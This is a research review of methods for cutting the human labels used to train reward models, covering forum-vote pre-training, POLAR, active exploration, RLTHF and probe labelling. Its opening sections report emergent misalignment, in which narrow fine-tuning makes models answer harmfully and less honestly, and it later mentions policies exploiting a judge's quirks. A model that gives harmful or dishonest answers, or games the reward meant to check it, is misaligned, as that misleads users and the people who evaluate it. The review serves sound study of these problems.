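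Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws began to give harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it appears in many model families and sizes, and even when training changes only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind. Fine-tuning on little data can also weaken a model's safety training, which is a related but separate problem.

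*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to other questions rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then pushed the model's internal activations in a direction that had represented honesty in the original model. This raised the honesty score to as much as 79.4% and reduced the share of misaligned answers to between 21% and 24%. The fine-tuned model therefore still represented honesty much as before, but used that representation differently.

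The state of the model before fine-tuning also helps predict where the damage will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded how Qwen models represented each test question before any narrow training. Those representations alone accounted for between 22% and 52% of the variation in how harmless the answers were afterwards. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that fitted the narrow data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They didn't find one, though they acknowledge that their runs may all have led to much the same solution.

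Nobody has established why narrow data has such broad effects, and the reported rates of misalignment are not very reliable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes evidence that these rates change substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that they don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

These experiments also used example answers, not preference labels. A bug in the 2019 work provides some evidence of what preference labels can teach. It reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was trained to produce text that labelers disliked, while still writing natural English. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The labels were meant to teach cheerfulness, but together with what GPT-2 had already learned, they had produced a reward that ranked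 sexually explicit text as a category below all other writing.

### When the base model guesses well

The same breadth can be an advantage. If labels taught only what they covered, 5,000 of them would be nearly useless, because users ask about far more than 5,000 things. Clymer and colleagues note that InstructGPT followed instructions in Spanish and about programming remarkably well, although its fine-tuning data contained few of either. On most ordinary requests, a good base model already tends towards an answer close to the one people want, so a few labels are enough to close the remaining gap.

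A network with random weights probably has worse tendencies than a pre-trained one. In the RoBERTa experiment, the models with the least pre-training relied most on superficial rules. Errors from the base model therefore justify checking what the labels taught, but not training from scratch.

More pre-training may not remove the problem, however. It made RoBERTa better at choosing grammatical rules, but Eisenstein and colleagues' largest reward models still disagreed with one another, and the difference between Gemma and Llama over "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size. Larger models may make better guesses about grammar because text provides clear evidence of its rules, but still disagree about values because text contains conflicting opinions about them.

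Accuracy on held-out labels doesn't show whether a base model has led to the intended reward, because a model that rewards accurate answers and one that rewards copying could both score highly. A better experiment would train reward models from several base models on the same 5,000 human labels, then find new answers on which they disagree, as Luo and colleagues did, and ask people to choose. If base models are usually close to what people want, such disagreements should be rare and mostly about near-ties. Clear disagreements should be common if the labels leave much of the reward undetermined, and people should then often choose against any given model.

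People would also need to judge the outputs of a policy trained on each reward model, because the reward models can agree with each other and still be wrong, as they were about lists.

Another test would measure how many labels it takes to correct a model's wrong guess about the intended behaviour. *Learning Which Features Matter* also covers the case where a small share of the training examples contradict the superficial rule. A similar test for summaries would add pairs in which an accurate paraphrase beats a copied sentence, and count how many are needed before the policy stops copying. If a few dozen were enough, the base model's tendencies would be easy to override once someone had noticed the problem, but needing tens of thousands would cancel much of the saving in labels from pre-training.

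*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) describes data that could extend this to values. A language model scores existing preference pairs against each of 66 values, so researchers can tune a model on one value at a time. For instance, they could tune Llama and Gemma on the same pairs about honesty, then measure the other 65 values to see how much of the change came from the labels and how much from the base model.

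## How much further can the number of human labels be cut?

Researchers have reported needing from half to less than a tenth of the usual human labels, on top of the saving from starting with a pre-trained model. Some give the reward model an extra round of training before the first human label. Others choose more carefully which answers people compare, or have a model label most of the pairs. Many of these methods save human labels by using far more labels from other sources, such as forum votes or a language model's judgements.

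### Training on forum votes first

A base model has usually read many forum discussions, but it has not been trained to predict which of two replies readers preferred. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a training stage for this, called preference model pre-training. They assembled millions of pairs from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia edits that editors had quickly reverted as suspected vandalism. The reward model trained first on these pairs and then on a small set of comparisons for the task.

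Askell and colleagues tested the extra stage on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries, on five datasets about ethics, and on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a description. With 500 pairs for the new task, the extra stage significantly raised average accuracy for models with more than about a billion parameters, but didn't seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs it still helped the large models, though less. They measured the benefit as extra accuracy with a fixed number of pairs, which doesn't translate directly into labels saved.

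They got better results when they kept the reward model from learning the forums' rankings. When readers preferred answer A to answer B, the researchers made two new pairs, each with the same text on both sides and a different word in front:

- A marked "good" should score higher than A marked "bad".
- B marked "bad" should score higher than B marked "good".

The loss no longer compares A's score with B's, so the model can learn what a good answer looks like without learning a ranking. Reddit votes, for example, might rank a joke above a careful explanation, and a reward model that had learned this ranking would need some of the new labels to unlearn it. The good-or-bad version was about 5% more accurate than ordinary ranking after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2% more accurate after 5,000.

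The same team also tried replacing the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model, so that the worse text needed no votes. This worked significantly better on HellaSwag and somewhat better on summaries, but the results on ethics were mixed. HellaSwag's wrong answers and many of the summaries also came from models, so the reward model may have gained from learning to spot machine-written text. That skill would help little in comparing two answers from the same policy.

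### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried the idea with 15 million pairs and models of up to 72 billion parameters. To choose a forum, they trained three 7-billion-parameter models, each on 800,000 pairs from a different forum. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4% on RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board still scored 83.3%, although most of RewardBench isn't about mathematics.

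They then trained models of three sizes on the Stack Exchange pairs. How much the extra votes helped depended on the test:

- On answers with planted errors, or well-written answers that missed the point, models of every size kept improving.
- On mathematics, code and factual questions, the 72-billion-parameter model kept improving, the 7-billion-parameter model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't improve on any.
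- On the general preferences of people or GPT-4, no model kept improving.

The lack of progress on general preferences matters most here, because those are what developers pay people to judge. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their model predicted 82% of votes correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. It gradually got better at predicting wins for shorter answers, and so relied less on length. Judges who like long answers would then disagree with it more often. After correction for length and formatting, the largest model had an advantage on most of these tests, but more votes still didn't help. Style can't be the whole explanation, because more votes also didn't help on HelpSteer2, where the correction made little difference.

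The votes were more useful as a first stage of training, before fine-tuning on other labels. The table shows how often 72-billion-parameter reward models picked the better answer after fine-tuning, with and without this forum stage. People labelled the smaller fine-tuning dataset, HelpSteer2, and GPT-4 rated the answers in the larger one, UltraFeedback. All scores include the correction for style.

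| Test | 7,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after votes | 100,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs after votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices between chatbots | 64.8 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 | 77.2 | 72.8 | 78.2 |
| Code | 60.8 | 69.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |
| Good-looking wrong answers | 83.1 | 89.8 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| Harmlessness | 69.4 | 70.3 | 69.6 | 68.4 |

When neither model went through the forum stage, the one trained on 7,000 pairs did worse than the one trained on 100,000 on 13 of the 18 reward-model tests. Adding the stage to only the 7,000-pair model made it the better of the two on 16 of the 18. The stage may therefore cut the labels needed about fourteenfold, but this factor is very uncertain because the two datasets differ in content and in who labelled them.

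The gains were largest in mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, so nobody needs to state a preference. The forum stage added less than two points on people's choices between chatbots. The researchers also say that rules and reference answers can now supervise many factual tasks, but that subjective tasks still require reward models. Forum votes therefore seem to save the fewest labels on subjective tasks, where human labels are hardest to replace.

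In Alibaba's training pipeline, a reward model that started from the forum stage raised a 32-billion-parameter policy's scores on the company's internal tests by 1 to 8 points. This suggests that the benefit carries over to the trained policy, at least on those tests.

### Learning to tell models apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, replaced the votes with a task that needs no human judgements. Their method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognise whether two texts came from the same language model. One model continues a passage x twice, giving A₁ and A₂, and a different model continues it once, giving B. The loss is

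loss = −log σ(r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B))

where r scores how well the last text matches the reference, A₁. The researchers generated continuations with 184 models and training checkpoints, and the larger of their two reward models trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens.

This first stage teaches a reward model how models differ, but not which differences people like. For the second stage, company staff therefore ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer served as the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. To use POLAR, a developer supplies a good answer to each prompt, and the policy earns more reward for answers consistent with it.

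The 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR picked the preferred answer 66.3% of the time before it was trained on human rankings, and 74.0% afterward. Choosing the answer most similar to the reference, as measured by OpenAI's text embeddings, was right 65.5% of the time. So the unsupervised stage alone taught the model little about preferences beyond resemblance to a good answer.

It did help when the reward model was then used to train a policy. The table gives the average score of an 8-billion-parameter policy on 20 benchmarks. The policy averaged 56.5 before this training.

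| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full POLAR | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Without the unsupervised stage | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Without that stage or reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The unsupervised stage accounts for about half of the total gain with the smaller reward model and just over a third with the larger one. The reference answers, which came from strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, also helped.

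Every version in the table used the same 150,000 rankings, so the experiment doesn't measure how many labels POLAR saves. POLAR also used more purpose-made labels than the version of WorldPM that Dou and colleagues compare it with. They count 15.1 million labels for WorldPM, but 15 million of those are forum votes, and only the other 100,000, which are UltraFeedback pairs, were purpose-made.

POLAR also replaces labelling with a lot of computing. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 graphics processors 175 hours, or about 160,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $320,000, enough to buy 3.2 million labels at ten cents each or about 460,000 at seventy cents. The expense makes sense if many tasks share the pre-trained reward model, but not for a single task that needs 5,000 labels.

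### Putting preferences into pre-training itself

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used preferences even earlier, during pretraining. In their best method, an automatic scorer rated the training text, and they put a marker before each passage to show whether it was acceptable. The model still learned from all the text, and a developer could later ask for acceptable text by starting the prompt with the "acceptable" marker. This is much like the "good" and "bad" labels that Askell and colleagues gave their reward models, but here the policy learns from the markers.

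The method reduced undesirable text up to tenfold. It also did much better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning with feedback, in which the model first learns the unwanted behaviour and is then trained to drop it. But the targets were offensive language, leaked personal details and badly formatted Python, all of which existing software could detect. For a preference that no software can score, people would first have to label enough examples to train a scorer, which would then have to be reliable across all the pre-training text.

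### Choosing which answers people compare

In the simplest form of RLHF, called offline, people label pairs of answers from the starting model, and all the training comes afterwards. Many of those labels are wasted, because the two answers say the same thing or because the policy soon stops writing answers like them. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, tried to avoid both problems. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, and repeated these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

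1. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. The reward model, which has 100 small networks attached to it, makes 100 separate predictions of which answer in each pair the rater will prefer.
3. The rater judges only the pair on which those predictions vary most.
4. The reward model and the small networks train on the 64 new labels.
5. The policy trains against the updated reward model, then writes the answers for the next batch.

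The variation in step 3 distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a near-tie between the answers. If all 100 networks put the chance at 50%, the variance is zero, and the answers are probably about equally good. If half put it at 90% and half at 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label will show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, where the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

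Updating the policy after every batch causes a problem of its own. Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then got rapidly worse. The researchers prevented this with a small change to the policy update, which multiplies the usual push towards an answer y by

P(y beats y′) − 1/2 + ε

where y′ is the other answer in the pair. If the reward model gives y a 70% chance of winning, then without ε the update pushes y up with a strength of 0.2 and y′ down by the same amount. If ε is 0.05, the strengths become 0.25 and 0.15. The researchers call ε an affirmative nudge. One likely reason it helps is that pushing an answer down frees probability for answers that the policy hasn't tried, and some of those are worse.

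With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues estimate that earlier methods for choosing which labels to collect improved label efficiency by two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because those studies used their own baselines and the tenfold figure includes the benefit of updating the policy continuously.

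A much larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, supplied all the labels in this experiment in place of people. Its mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, whereas people disagree about taste and share biases such as a preference for long answers. The same reward model also judged the final policies on 1,000 new prompts, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well, and a method that appeared more efficient might only have found those quirks sooner.

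Using human labelers would also change how developers buy labels. At 64 labels per batch, 20,000 labels take about 313 rounds, and the model has to train between rounds. With the weekly deliveries Lambert describes, those rounds would take six years. If 64 people worked at the same time and each took a minute per label, they could finish in a little over five hours, plus training time.

### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

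Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match offline RLHF with a billion. They fitted each method's win rate against the starting policy with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants for each method. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of well-chosen ones. The exponent is the b of the new method divided by the b of the offline one. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, this ratio has to be about 2.2. If it were 1.5, the saving at a million labels would be about 70-fold.

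The projection is therefore very sensitive to b, and it extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the experiment's 200,000 labels. The measured tenfold saving is much better supported.

Even a measured saving in labels can make a modest improvement look large, because performance grows so slowly with more labels. Suppose the gain from training is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of labels, the formula that best fitted Aouad and colleagues' results. A method that produced 10% more gain from 20,000 labels would then match an ordinary method with about 160,000, and its developers could report an eightfold saving.

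### Having people correct a model's labels

A language model can label every pair, leaving people to correct the labels that are probably wrong. To find those labels, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on the language model's labels and calculates how much higher the reward model scores the chosen answer in each pair than the rejected one. A large gap means the label fits the general pattern and is probably right, while a small or negative gap suggests a mistake.

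The method sorts the pairs by this gap and uses sharp bends in the resulting curve to decide which labels to keep or reverse. It keeps those with the largest positive gaps and reverses those with strongly negative gaps. For example, if the language model preferred A but the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 5, the method may switch the label to B without asking anyone. People check labels starting with the pairs just above the cutoff for automatic reversal. A new reward model then trains on their corrections and the most trustworthy of the other labels, and the process repeats.

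On HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries, the researchers report matching a fully human-labelled dataset with 6 to 7% of the human labels. Policies trained on the resulting data did better than those trained on human labels alone. The researchers credit careful data selection for this improvement, but noise in the human labels, which is considerable on HH-RLHF, may also have contributed.

The percentage may overstate the practical saving. For a dataset of 100,000 pairs, 6 to 7% is still 6,000 to 7,000 labels, and a few thousand labels on randomly chosen pairs are enough for some tasks. The pairs people label are also the hardest, so each label probably takes longer and is more likely to be wrong.

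The method can also miss errors that the language model makes consistently. If the language model always rates longer answers higher, the reward model will learn to do the same, the gaps will be large, and nobody will look at those pairs. Xu and colleagues have people check some of the most confident labels, but fewer than 0.1% of the dataset, which is under 100 labels in 100,000 pairs. That is enough to show that the language model is getting the task wrong altogether, but not that it is wrong in a few per cent of cases.

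### Spreading 500 labels over 50,000 pairs

Language models are poor substitutes for people whose tastes differ from the majority's. Galatolo and Beloucif therefore used linear probes they had trained on 500 human-labelled pairs to label up to 50,000 more, and trained policies on the resulting labels. For the table, a language model compared these policies' answers with those of policies trained by DPO directly on real HH-RLHF labels. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons that the probe's policy won, then the percentage it lost.

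| Model | Against 500 real labels | Against 1,000 | Against 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 |

For four of the five models, training on real labels began to outperform training on the probe's labels at between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels, so 500 labels used with the probe were worth two to five times as many. For Gemma, this happened before 1,000. With 500 comparisons per cell, differences of less than about eight points could be chance, so these points could easily be somewhat earlier or later.

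The researchers also report that their method is competitive with training on 50 to 100 times as many real labels, particularly with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO policies trained on the probe's labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. Something other than label quality must have caused those results, so the method's success with IPO against real labels is not good evidence that the probe's labels were accurate.

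The probe's 50,000 labels contain no human judgements beyond the original 500, and the probe repeats each mistake on every similar pair, so the policy learns the mistake too. Human labels keep adding information, which is probably why they overtake the probe so early.

The method best suits a community that can supply a few hundred labels but not several thousand. In a small test on PRISM, which covers people from many backgrounds, policies trained on the probe's labels matched or beat those trained on all the real labels in most settings. The test measured only how similar each answer was to the one a person had preferred, not whether people liked the answer.

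### Fewer human labels or fewer labels?

The table separates the labels that people made for the task from everything else that each method learned from.

| Source | Human labels for the task | Other sources of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 500 to 5,000 pairs in the small-data tests | Millions of pairs from forums and Wikipedia edits |
| Wang and colleagues | About 7,000 pairs in the smallest test | 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange votes |
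| Dou and colleagues | 150,000 rankings | 3.6 trillion tokens, grouped by the model that wrote them |
| Asghari and colleagues | None | Under 20,000 choices by a simulated rater |
| Xu and colleagues | 6 to 7% of the dataset | A language model's labels for the rest |
| Galatolo and Beloucif | 500 pairs | Up to 50,000 pairs labelled by a probe |

Only Asghari and colleagues reduced the total number of labels, and they have not yet shown that this works with human labelers. The others saved human labels by adding cheaper feedback, which can introduce other preferences. Stack Exchange votes, for instance, reflect what the site's users like, and a language model's labels reflect its earlier training.

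These experiments tested the methods separately, and the savings may not multiply. If forum votes and well-chosen pairs each cut the labels needed tenfold, using both might cut them less than a hundredfold, because the reward model would already have learned from the votes some of what the chosen pairs were meant to teach. Training on votes could also make some mistakes harder to find. The 100 small networks share the same underlying model, so if it had learned from votes to prefer the wrong kind of answer, all 100 might agree on that answer, and the method would not select the pair for human labeling.
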